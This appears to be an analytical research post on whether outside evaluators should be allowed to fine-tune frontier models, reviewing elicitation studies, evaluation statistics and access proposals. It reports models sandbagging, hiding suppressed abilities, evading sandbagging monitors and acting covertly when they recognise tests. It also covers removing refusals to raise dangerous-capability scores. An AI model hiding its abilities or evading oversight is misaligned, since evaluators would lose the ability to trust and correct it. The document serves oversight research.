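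METR's project comes closest to what such a measurement would need. Within the agreed limits, METR sets its own priorities and can repeat and refine "elicitation experiments". In describing the access, OpenAI mentions sampling checkpoints (collecting their answers) but does not mention changing their weights. METR could still make a related comparison by giving the same well-designed prompts to an early and a late checkpoint to see what OpenAI's own training had added, much as it did with GPT-4 in 2024.

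The other agreements have tighter limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under rules that limit its access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests on the models, and it can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. The published terms do not mention fine-tuning. They bar Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

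Critics saw the pilot as a retreat from what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz agreed that it fell short of the pledge, but he welcomed the choice of evaluators and hoped the pilot would lead to more.

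The agreements let evaluators disclose more than earlier ones did. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can explain how redactions limit its findings, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. If OpenAI refuses to let an evaluator fine-tune a model, the refusal should therefore become public, at least in Transluce's case.

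### What the missing comparison means

METR's study of GPT-4 is still the closest thing to an outside comparison of fine-tuning and prompting on a closed frontier model, but OpenAI did the relevant training and the tasks were mostly harmless. A more direct comparison may exist in a little-known paper or under a nondisclosure agreement.

The lack of published results does not show that fine-tuning adds little to such models, because an evaluator who only prompts a model does not learn what score she would have reached by training it. It also does not show that developers have refused requests to fine-tune. Evaluators may not have asked, or may have preferred to use a week's access for tests that were ready to run. A developer may also have run the experiment itself and kept the result private, particularly if the gain seemed too small to report.

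Estimating the gain from fine-tuning a model like GPT-6.2 Astra requires extrapolating from smaller open models, and it is hard to say whether the estimate would be too high or too low. Developers train their best models heavily as agents, which according to METR's second lesson should leave less for an evaluator to add. But METR drew that lesson from a GPT-4 agent that solved 38% of some fairly easy tasks and had not been fine-tuned for them.

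## How large and how consistent the gains are across studies

Gains vary so widely across the published studies that no single figure is typical. For models that already comply with requests and that nobody has altered to hide an ability, task-specific fine-tuning has changed scores by between −9 and +42 percentage points, compared with the best result without it. The large gains in this range come from open models trained on a stronger model's solutions. Gains are larger still when the original model refuses to answer or when researchers have suppressed its ability.

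### The results side by side

The baseline in the table is the best score each study reports for the same model without training on the task. A dash marks a figure that a study leaves out or shows only in a plot. A ± figure is a rough 95% margin, calculated from the number of exercises as if the two scores were independent.

| Study | Model | Test | Baseline (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Gain (points) | Uncertainty | Revealed or taught |
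|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, anti-refusal training only | Gryphon Free Response | 0 | 62.5 | +62.5 | – | Revealed |
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, complying and browsing | Eight biology tests | 24.6 to 75.4 | 25.7 to 75.7 | −1.8 to +4.6 | Several points | Unclear |
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Professional CTFs, pass@12 | – | – | Slight | Within the original's interval | Unclear |
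| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | InterCode CTF (36 exercises) | 63 | 54 | −9 | – | Unclear |
| Zhuo and colleagues, *Cyber-Zero* | Qwen3 32B | InterCode CTF (91) | 65.9 | 82.4 | +16.5 | ±12 | Probably mostly taught |
| Same | Same | NYU CTF (192) | 4.7 | 13.5 | +8.8 | ±6 | Same |
| Same | Same | Cybench (40) | 5.0 | 17.5 | +12.5 | ±14 | Same |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | CyberGym (1,507) | 9.8 | 51.3 | +41.5 | ±3 | Probably both |
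| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | CyberGym (1,507) | 54.5 | 63.2 | +8.7 | ±3 | Probably both |
| Kaunismaa and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, refusals removed | Eight chemical weapons tasks | 17.5% of the gap to Claude | 38.8% of the gap | – | Standard error of 1.9 on the baseline | Partly taught |
| Che and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, original | WMDP biology | 75 | 71 | −4 | – | – |
| Che and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, eight unlearned versions | WMDP biology | 27 to 39 | 36 to 71 | +7 to +40 | – | Revealed |
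| Taylor and colleagues | Oak, hiding 13 points | Hacking exercises (78) | – | – | +35 | – | 13 revealed, 22 unexplained |
| Taylor and colleagues | Baobab, hiding nothing | Hard science questions | – | – | +10 | – | Unclear |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Locked 7B models | Programming, mathematics | – | – | Most of the hidden gap | – | Revealed |
| Le and colleagues | Eleven locked models | Science questions | – | – | 90 to 103% of the hidden gap | – | Revealed |
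| Niyigaba and colleagues | Four locked Mistral models | Multiple choice | 28 to 61 | 21 to 58 | −30 to +6 | Standard deviation of 17 between runs of one model | Revealed, where it gained |

The baselines differ a lot in quality. Zhuo and colleagues and Li and colleagues used a good scaffold but ordinary prompts, so a better prompt might have produced some of their gains without fine-tuning. The 63% for Wei and colleagues is the agent's score after it redesigned its own workflow. Compared with the unmodified agent, the self-trained model lost only about one point, and the paper's main text reports a small improvement for another version. For Che and colleagues, the fine-tuned column shows the best result from six tampering methods, some of which edit activations. The gpt-oss biology scores are approximate.

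Within a single study, fine-tuning often improves every model tested. All three Qwen3 models in *Cyber-Zero* improved on all three tests, and all three of Li and colleagues' models improved. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* repeated its chemistry experiment on four open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Each closed part of the gap to Claude, from 24.7% for the smallest to 38.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. But models in the same study share training data and test questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across the same number of separate studies.

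### What goes with large gains

Refusals in the baseline are the best-understood cause. They account for the 62.5-point jump in the first row, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards also raised dangerous capability scores in the Llama and Qwen families. The evidence for hidden ability is nearly as strong, since several teams have deliberately hidden an ability in a model and then recovered it with a little training.

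In both chemistry and hacking, the largest gains among ordinary models came with training on examples from a stronger model. Llama gained little or nothing in chemistry from its own text or from textbooks. Even textbooks rewritten as questions and answers, to match the format of the successful data, closed −1.7% of the gap, with a standard error of 2.7. The Qwen hacking agent likewise gained little from its own 33 successful transcripts, whereas thousands of transcripts from DeepSeek-V3 helped other Qwen models a lot. However, training on a stronger model's examples usually also meant more data or better questions, and only the chemistry study kept the amount of text about equal.

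Models with little earlier post-training may gain more on dangerous tasks, but this is a conjecture. OpenAI's general post-training added 26 points to a GPT-4 agent, but on mostly harmless tasks. Li and colleagues' weakest model on CyberGym gained the most, which fits the conjecture. In chemistry, however, the smallest model closed the smallest share of its gap. A low starting score leaves more room to improve, but a small model may be less able to learn from the examples.

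### What goes with small gains

Wallace and colleagues attribute the small hacking gain to gpt-oss's extensive earlier training as an agent. They make the same argument about AI research skills, where they expect the elicitation gap to be small already, and they did not try task-specific fine-tuning on those tasks. The explanation is plausible but rests on one model, so it too is a conjecture. Qwen3.8-27B already solved more than half of CyberGym and still gained almost 9 points, which suggests that a competent agent can improve further.

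Fine-tuning shows a smaller gain when compared with a strong prompt, because the prompt already produces part of the improvement. In the chemistry study, fine-tuning closed 38.8% of the gap compared with the plain model, but only 21 percentage points more than the best prompt did. The size of this effect in hacking is unknown because the studies that found large hacking gains did not test strong prompts.

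Prompting and fine-tuning may also fail on the same tasks. In the chemistry experiment that varied the amount of training data, fine-tuning closed the smallest share of the gap on the same three tasks where worked examples in the prompt did worst. If this pattern were common, fine-tuning would help least on the tasks where evaluators had struggled with prompts, but the observation comes from eight tasks and one model.

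### Biases in the comparison

Few studies put equal effort into fine-tuning and prompting. The chemistry prompts held at most 50 examples, while the training set held 5,000. OpenAI combined its own reinforcement learning software with what it called basic scaffolds. Both choices favor fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues gave each method the same computing budget, which is fairer, but a budget of eight GPU-hours favors methods that need no training. They also suggest that evaluators increase the number of attempts until they can show that the score has stopped rising. Doing the same for prompts and training data would make it much clearer whether either method had reached its limit.

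Developers' policies don't specify how much elicitation effort is enough. Stelling and colleagues credit one developer's framework with tying its elicitation effort, including fine-tuning, to the resources of likely attackers. They add that the framework could specify those resources and the amount of computing power used for fine-tuning. Without such figures, an outsider can't tell whether a small measured gain reflects a small elicitation gap or little effort by the developer.

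Choosing the version of a model that scores highest on a test inflates its score on that test. Taylor and colleagues kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the evaluation. If ten stages were equally good and chance independently moved each score by about 4 points, the highest score would be about 6 points too high on average. For hacking, OpenAI avoided this by using Cybench to decide when to stop training and a separate set of challenges for the final score.

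The same bias can favor prompting. For their comparison at a fixed budget, Wei and colleagues used the setting of each method that performed best on the test exercises, which favors methods with more settings to choose from. Taylor and colleagues' testers tried so many combinations of prompts, models and tests that they struggled to repeat each one often enough to trust the result. Picking the best of many prompts after one run each would overstate how well prompting works in the same way.

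Overlap between training and test material mostly favors fine-tuning. OpenAI's biology training data included one part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology benchmarks, and ProtocolQA is another part. The two parts test different skills, but training on one could still teach the model what the benchmark's makers expect. Since the gain on ProtocolQA was only 2.6 points, the overlap can't have helped much. Overlap is a greater concern for Li and colleagues' much larger gains on CyberGym.

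Studies that find no gain may also go unpublished, which would make fine-tuning look better than it is. Other pressures have the opposite effect, because developers have a commercial reason to publish small gains before a release, and researchers may withhold large ones because they are dangerous. The studies are too few, and their measures too different, to estimate the net effect. Some disappointing results are published, but mainly in papers that also report a more striking finding.

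### What a test of 36 or 40 exercises can detect

An agent that solves 21 of 36 exercises, with one attempt at each, scores 58%, and the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate on exercises of this kind runs from 42% to 73%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson intervals, which are designed for proportions, and Bayesian methods for small tests. The more common formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals from that formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

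The common formula for a confidence interval fails when a model gets everything wrong, because the interval then has zero width. On OpenAI's five cyber ranges, where gpt-oss solved nothing without hints, the formula would imply certainty that the success rate is zero. If each range counts as one trial, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 43%.

To measure a gain, an evaluator should compare the two versions of the model exercise by exercise. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends this because the comparison cancels noise that both versions share, such as how hard each exercise is. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical tests for language models, gives a formula for the smallest gain that such a comparison can reliably detect:

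$$\text{MDE} = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

MDE is the minimum detectable effect, *n* is the number of exercises, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions across exercises. The *z* terms depend on the error rates the evaluator accepts. They add up to 2.80 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain.

With one attempt per exercise, each difference is +1 (newly solved), −1 (newly failed) or 0. If the two versions get different results on 30% of the exercises and the true gain is *g*, the standard deviation of the differences is *σ* = √(0.30 − *g*²). With 36 exercises, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) equals *g* when *g* = 0.23, or 23 percentage points.

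More attempts per exercise reduce the part of *σ* that comes from luck. In a 2024 example by Miller, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites, sampling more answers per question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. The last column below assumes many attempts per exercise, with a remaining standard deviation of 25 points in the gain between exercises.

| Exercises | Smallest detectable gain, one attempt each | Smallest detectable gain, many attempts each |
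|---|---|---|
| 36 (Wei and colleagues' InterCode test) | 23 points | 12 points |
| 40 (Cybench) | 22 points | 11 points |
| 192 (NYU CTF) | 11 points | 5 points |
| 1,507 (CyberGym) | 4 points | 2 points |

The 30% and the 25 points are assumed values, which an evaluator would have to estimate from a pilot run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises doing this calculation before the evaluation starts and warns that a small pilot can understate the variation. On the same assumptions, detecting a 5-point gain with single attempts would take about 930 exercises.

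Wei and colleagues ran each exercise 12 times, so the last column fits their study better. Their test would probably have missed a true gain of 5 points from self-training. Their published intervals don't show this because they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of exercises, as OpenAI's intervals for hacking do.

Even the 12.5-point gain on Cybench for Qwen3 32B is uncertain on its own. Training raised the number of solved exercises from two to seven. The evidence is strongest if the model kept the original two and added five. Even then, if training made no difference and each changed result was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all five would go in the same direction about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The gains on the two larger tests make it much more likely that the improvement is real, though its size on professional-level exercises remains uncertain.

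Differences are harder to detect when successes are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculated the chance that each of eight safety test suites would detect a halving of a model's rate of harmful answers, from 1% to 0.5%. The chance ranged from 15% to 59%, and reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. A similar change would be about as hard to detect in a hacking agent that solves one exercise in a hundred.

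According to that paper, a test too small to compare two models can also be large enough to limit how high one model's true score could be. The fully trained gpt-oss scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA's 108 questions, with a Wilson interval from about 21% to 37%. The test can't establish whether biology training added 2.6 points or none, but it shows that this version was well below the expert baseline of 54%.

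### Hidden abilities against ordinary models

Results differ most between experiments on suppressed abilities, where fine-tuning on a few examples can add dozens of points, and tests of models as their developers trained them, where the same amount of training often adds little. Che and colleagues found both patterns on the same biology test. Tampering scored 7 to 40 points higher than the best prompt on the eight unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, but 4 points lower on the original. The model family, test and methods were the same, so the difference probably comes from the suppression.

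On that reading, the two sets of results are compatible, because fine-tuning is very good at undoing suppression and most ordinary models have little suppression left once they stop refusing. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that a locked model tests only whether a method finds abilities that some prompt could also reach. Such a test may be a poor guide to the harm a model could do after training that teaches it something new.

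The small gains on ordinary models don't rule out hidden abilities. Jang and colleagues, who modeled one of their experiments on OpenAI's biology tests, warn that a model that recognizes such training could avoid further restrictions by hiding what it can do. OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss on good hacking demonstrations was a partial check for this, but the company reports no equivalent check in biology.

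The results for Oak and gpt-oss are harder to reconcile. Training on one demonstration raised Oak's score by 22 points beyond what its lock had hidden, while training gpt-oss on many successful solutions from a stronger model produced no clear gain. Practice with tools and the selection of Oak's best score may explain part of the difference. Repeating the one-demonstration experiment on an unlocked Llama 3.3 70B, Oak's base model, with separate exercises for choosing the checkpoint, would show how much of the 22 points an ordinary model gains.

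## Whether the gains justify a right to fine-tune for outside evaluators

A developer can refuse when an outside evaluator asks to fine-tune an unreleased closed model on hacking tasks. A general right to fine-tune, set by contract, industry standard or law, would make agreement the default. The published gains support such a right for models that attackers will also be able to fine-tune. For closed models that no customer can train, the gains support it mainly when there is reason to suspect that the model is hiding an ability or that someone could steal its weights.

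### What the proposals ask for

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal, which sorts access by how far into the model it reaches. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the output, possibly from a helpful-only model. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, unfiltered. White-box access gives the evaluator the full internals and lets her choose the loss function for fine-tuning, which is the formula that training minimizes.

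Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues then define three access levels, which also cover information about the model and time to test it.

| Level | Model access | Fine-tuning | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | None | Minor updates and new models that pose little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | On the evaluator's own data | Releases with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Also with a custom loss function | Step changes in capabilities, or releases that depend on the test results |

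Reinforcement learning with the evaluator's own grader has no entry in this scheme, although evaluators need it for tasks that nobody can demonstrate.

The levels are meant to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but which doesn't specify what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues read the Code as requiring at least AL1, so on their reading a developer could comply without offering any fine-tuning. They consider AL2 the current state of the art, partly because OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune models on custom data before. They think frontier companies could clearly provide it today. They base the levels on earlier literature, expert discussions and the wording of the Code, and don't measure how much fine-tuning adds to a score.

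Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, calls for fine-tuning access more directly. It lists fine-tuning as part of the minimum access that evaluators should have, along with unedited reasoning and models with reduced safeguards. The post is about loss of control, not misuse by people, and mainly concerns the risk that models behave better when they recognize a test. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13.2% of cases, and in 24.2% after researchers removed the parts of its written reasoning about being tested. The experiment involved no fine-tuning. The post explains why evaluators need the other two kinds of access, but not what fine-tuning would add.

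Other proposals leave fine-tuning to a general rule on access. The summary of Brundage and colleagues' paper on frontier auditing has no separate rule for fine-tuning, but it recommends access to model internals, training processes and staff in proportion to an audit's scope and the intended level of assurance. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026. None of its five conditions mentions fine-tuning, but the fifth is access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees.

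In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) also want evaluators to have the same access as comparable employees. They don't name fine-tuning in their executive summary's recommendations, but they mention it elsewhere as a way to study models partway through training. They think testing a finished model before release typically requires only the ability to query it, which is hard to reconcile with Apollo Research's minimum.

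Equal access lets embedded evaluators ask to fine-tune models on dangerous tasks if the company's own risk team does so. It may not give them that right at companies whose risk teams never do, so the rule is weakest where outside fine-tuning would add most.

Draft EU rules would go further, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). As of April, the draft gave the European Commission model weights and every level of access that a provider's own employees have. The Commission could use the weights to fine-tune a model itself, but this power would belong to the regulator, not to independent evaluators in general.

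### The argument for a right

None of these proposals sets out a full argument for fine-tuning in particular. Such an argument needs four premises:

1. Fine-tuning finds dangerous abilities that prompting misses.
2. The difference could change a safety decision.
3. Developers' own fine-tuning is not enough.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost.

### Does fine-tuning find what prompting misses?

The gains clearly justify a right to fine-tune for outside evaluators when somebody has suppressed an ability. Short fine-tuning runs restored unlearned biology knowledge that prompting mostly failed to recover. A team that spent 160 hours working with prompts and transcripts judged Cedar, a sandbagging model, fit to deploy.

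A skeptic could reply that researchers built those models to hide something. There seems to be no published case of fine-tuning revealing a dangerous ability in a frontier model after competent prompting had missed it. In ordinary open models, the largest gains came from training on a stronger model's solutions, which probably taught much of the skill.

This is a good reason not to expect a large gain from any particular model. But evaluators also test for rare problems, and a test can be worth running even if it usually finds nothing. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 new models hide a large part of some dangerous ability. Suppose also that a short fine-tuning run sharply raises the score in 90% of those models, and in 10% of models that hide nothing and only needed an example.

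| | Score jumps | No jump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides an ability | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Hides nothing | 98 | 882 | 980 |

Only 18 of the 116 jumps, or 16%, would come from a model that was hiding something, so a jump would be a reason to look closer but would prove little by itself. The absence of a jump would be more informative, because it would reduce the chance of a hidden ability from 2% to about 0.2%.

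The 90% detection rate is the doubtful assumption. Fine-tuning on the wrong tasks missed what Oak was hiding, and a model that can tell training from real use may go back to sandbagging afterwards. If the run detected only half of hidden abilities, the chance that a model was hiding one after a result with no jump would be 1.1%, making that result much less reassuring.

The first premise therefore holds for suppressed abilities but remains unproven for ordinary frontier models. It also supports modest access, since a check for suppression needs only a few good examples that match the test and a comparison model to show how much a model that isn't suppressing abilities gains from the same training.

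### Could the difference change a decision?

A higher score affects a decision only if it brings the model close to a threshold. After its training, gpt-oss was still about 26 points below the expert baseline on ProtocolQA, so a few more points would not have changed the decision. If the model had started at 52%, the 2.6 points that biology training seems to have added would have taken it past the experts' 54%.

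The most serious objection to a right to fine-tune is that GPT-5.5 passed such baselines without fine-tuning, and that Anthropic already applies the protections for known weapons to Mythos 5.1, so higher scores would not change whether those protections apply.

The remaining decisions concern higher thresholds, such as whether a model could help create new kinds of biological threat. Better elicitation could change those decisions, but the abilities involved are also the hardest to draw out by fine-tuning. Supervised training requires demonstrations of how to invent such a threat, which few people, if any, could provide, and grading a model's attempts for reinforcement learning could require a laboratory.

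The second premise holds only for models that fall just short of a threshold, on a test where they could still improve and a task that someone can demonstrate or grade. An evaluator can often identify these models in advance by comparing their distance from the threshold with the gains from similar training elsewhere.

### Is developers' own fine-tuning enough?

Developers have the weights, the training software and the staff. OpenAI has argued that few outside organizations could match its training, and that outsiders' time is better spent checking its work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, likewise describes outside assessments as a complement to a developer's own, to be used where appropriate.

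This division of labor works only if the developer has done some training for others to check. Public reports of task-specific fine-tuning are rare for closed models, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a small reported gain reflects a weak attempt. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating the company's choices. The choice of training data matters just as much in fine-tuning, as the mistake about Oak showed.

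These problems are reasons to fine-tune the model and to have somebody independent decide how, but the evaluator's own staff need not run the training. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) suggest a remedy that involves no outside access. Regulation would require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. A developer who had only prompted a model would then have to explain why that was enough. But Barnett and Thiergart also think that many such assumptions cannot currently be justified well, so such a rule might still lead to fine-tuning.

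The third premise is true where developers don't fine-tune, or don't let anyone else influence how they do it. A developer could make it largely untrue by training the model to an outsider's specification and sharing the results.

### Is the benefit worth the cost?

Letting outside evaluators fine-tune a model creates a security risk. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the British think tank RUSI, rates access that lets outsiders change a model as the riskiest kind. The study calls its ratings indicative, and the category covers direct edits to weights and safety controls as well as fine-tuning. Training a separate copy inside a sealed environment, one of the controls the study lists, should be safer because no other user receives the altered copy. That copy and its training data would still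 be dangerous if they leaked.

Granting this access also requires legal agreements. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest a contractual "safe harbor", in which the developer promises not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. The parties would also need to agree on what happens if a court demands the evaluators' records. Negotiating such terms takes time, though a standard contract would reduce the work.

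Short testing windows may be a bigger obstacle than either. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They add that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. If evaluators had only a week, a right to fine-tune would mainly benefit teams that had already built their training data.

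Such a team could spread the cost of its data by reusing it on many models. Ten expert answers, which a small organization could afford, may be enough to check for suppression on short questions with definite answers, but teaching a skill takes far more. The data also goes out of date, because demonstrations that are worse than a model's own best work can hold its score down. A set written for a 2025 model might make a 2026 model look weaker than it is. The evaluators could replace old examples with the new model's own successful answers, but only on tasks where they can recognize success.

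Small fine-tuning runs probably meet the fourth premise, especially if the developer already has a training interface. Large runs are harder to justify as a standard right, since few outside teams could use them well and the developer would pay most of the cost.

### Alternatives to a right

A helpful-only model is the alternative that requires the least work from evaluators, because they need no training data. The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* treats it as the minimum that developers should share with outside evaluators, and describes training on similar tasks as a "bonus" in developers' own tests. A helpful-only model can still underperform on a few selected tasks.

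With more time and computing power for prompting, evaluators could build better scaffolds, run more attempts and investigate odd results, which would help with almost every model. On a small budget, repeated attempts improved a hacking agent far more than training it on its own successes did. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that evaluators need fewer samples for a precise estimate if they can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Even with plenty of time, prompting remains unreliable for revealing suppressed capabilities.

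Activation editing can match fine-tuning on many password-locked models when evaluators have examples of honest behavior, but they often don't. It also requires more access under the classification by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, who count fine-tuning on custom data and observing some activations as grey-box access, but changing activations freely as white-box. As a compromise, Apollo Research proposes that developers who have already found ways to make a model less aware that it is being tested could give outsiders the adjusted model without access to its internals.

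The closest substitute for letting an evaluator fine-tune a model herself is for the developer to do it to her specification. She would supply the examples, choose the settings and receive the trained model to query. A closed model would normally be trained on the developer's computers either way, so the two arrangements differ mainly in who can start a run and how often. If every run had to go through an engineer and took a day, she would get about five in a working week. With direct access to a fine-tuning interface, she might get dozens. The number of runs matters because results can vary widely between datasets and even between repeated runs.

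The evaluator would also have to trust that the developer followed her instructions. She could partly check this by including a few invented facts in the training data and asking the returned model about them. If it answered correctly, the developer had used her data, though this wouldn't prove that the developer had used the right settings.

| Option | Can it reveal an ability hidden on a few tasks? | Can it show what an attacker could teach the model? | Main drawback |
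|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Not reliably | No | May still underperform selectively |
| More time and computing for prompts | Not reliably | No | May delay the release |
| Activation editing | Yes, with honest examples | No | Deep access to internals |
| Fine-tuning by the developer to the evaluator's specification | Usually, with matching data | Yes | Depends on the developer's cooperation |
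| Fine-tuning by the evaluator | Usually, with matching data | Partly, limited by her resources | Security risk, and skill and data she may lack |

For most purposes, having the developer fine-tune the model to the evaluator's specification offers much of the benefit of direct access with less security risk. Direct access is more valuable when the evaluator needs many quick runs or has reason to doubt the developer's cooperation. A rule could let the developer choose either arrangement, provided that it completes an agreed number of runs within the testing window.

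### An open-weight model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any evaluator or attacker can fine-tune the model without asking. A formal right to fine-tune matters only before then, when a bad test result can still stop the release, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The case for a right to fine-tune is strongest when the developer is about to release a model's weights, because the risk then includes skills that fine-tuning teaches the model as well as those it reveals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues also say that fine-tuning access is especially valuable for models that users can modify. The security objection is weaker than usual, since the developer will soon give away the weights it would otherwise protect. The evaluator would still have to guard her training data and any dangerous version of the model she made.

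An evaluator with four weeks can't match attackers who will have years, better data and methods that nobody has invented yet. Her result would be only a lower bound, and a low score could create false confidence. That is a reason to combine her work with the developer's. The developer can do the large-scale training under outside review, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, while outside specialists try smaller runs in the fields they know best. If their scores differ, it is safer to rely on the higher one, provided it comes from tasks that were not used in training.

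The right would matter less for a model much weaker than the open models that attackers can already download.

### A closed model that customers can fine-tune

When customers can train a closed model through an interface that screens their data, an attacker can use only the training methods on offer and data that passes the screen.

If a developer is going to offer customers a fine-tuning interface, outside evaluators should at least be able to use it first. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends fine-tuning access in this situation, a more specific position than the one in its September letter. The UK AI Security Institute lists opening a fine-tuning interface as one of the changes to a released model that call for new testing. Early access should also be easy for the developer to provide, since the interface already exists.

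If evaluators signed up like any other customer after launch, as a developer might suggest, attackers could be using the interface at the same time. The evaluators would also see only what happens with the screen switched on, and the developer might suspend their accounts for submitting dangerous data.

Evaluators learn more by testing with the training-data screen on and then with it off. Suppose a model scores 40% on a hacking test with good prompts, 45% after training on data that the screen accepts, and 60% after training on unfiltered data. Customers could apparently gain about 5 points from fine-tuning, while the screen blocks another 15. The developer would then have good reason to test the screen thoroughly. If the unfiltered score were also 45%, the screen would matter much less for this skill.

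The right could be limited to the training methods that customers can use. If customers can only submit examples for the model to imitate, an evaluator who used a custom loss function would be testing an attack that no customer could carry out. The developer would have to extend the evaluator's access whenever it gave customers a new training method.

### A closed model that customers cannot fine-tune

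Here fine-tuning is useful mainly for checking whether a model has abilities that a clever prompt might elicit. An outside evaluator with a helpful-only model, a good scaffold and enough time should find most of these, and the developer could check for the rest with a short fine-tuning run to the evaluator's specification. The case for giving the evaluator her own right to fine-tune is weak by default, particularly if she has only a week and many other tests to run.

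The case for a right to fine-tune is stronger when a model is suspected of sandbagging. Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote OpenAI's finding that Astra, when prompted, can underperform on tests "in ways that evade even sandbagging-specific monitors." This doesn't show that Astra does so without being prompted. But one reason Redwood Research gave for trusting a prompted score was that the model couldn't work out how to sandbag, and a developer can hardly say that about Astra.

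A right to fine-tune when a model may be hiding its abilities could depend on warning signs, such as a score well below the trend from earlier models, a sudden weakness on a few dangerous tasks, or the model's written reasoning about the consequences of doing well. The evaluator would then run a short check for suppression on the suspect tasks, preferably with supervised fine-tuning, since a model can resist reinforcement learning more easily.

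The weakness of this rule is that a model may sandbag well enough to give no warning signs. Occasional checks on randomly chosen tasks would help, and short runs take little enough compute to make that practical. Apollo Research also wants outsiders to examine the training run, including intermediate versions of the model, its training data and its reward signals. It argues that testing only the final model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Such a review could reveal how a model came to hide an ability, but the reviewers would need some of the developer's most sensitive information.

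Skills that a model can be taught by fine-tuning also matter if its weights could be stolen. How much the fine-tuned score should count depends on how likely theft is and who the thief would be. If a developer has strong evidence that it could keep out the thieves it worries about, it can reasonably rely on tests that assume query access. Without such evidence, it should test the model much as it would test one with open weights.

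A state-backed thief could also have more computing power and expertise than any outside evaluator, so the developer is better placed to do the heavy training, with outsiders choosing or reviewing the data. The developer could do this once for each major model and skip minor updates. If evaluators need to run the training themselves, they should preferably do it at the developer's offices, on the developer's machines. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that remote access this deep gives attackers another possible route to the weights.
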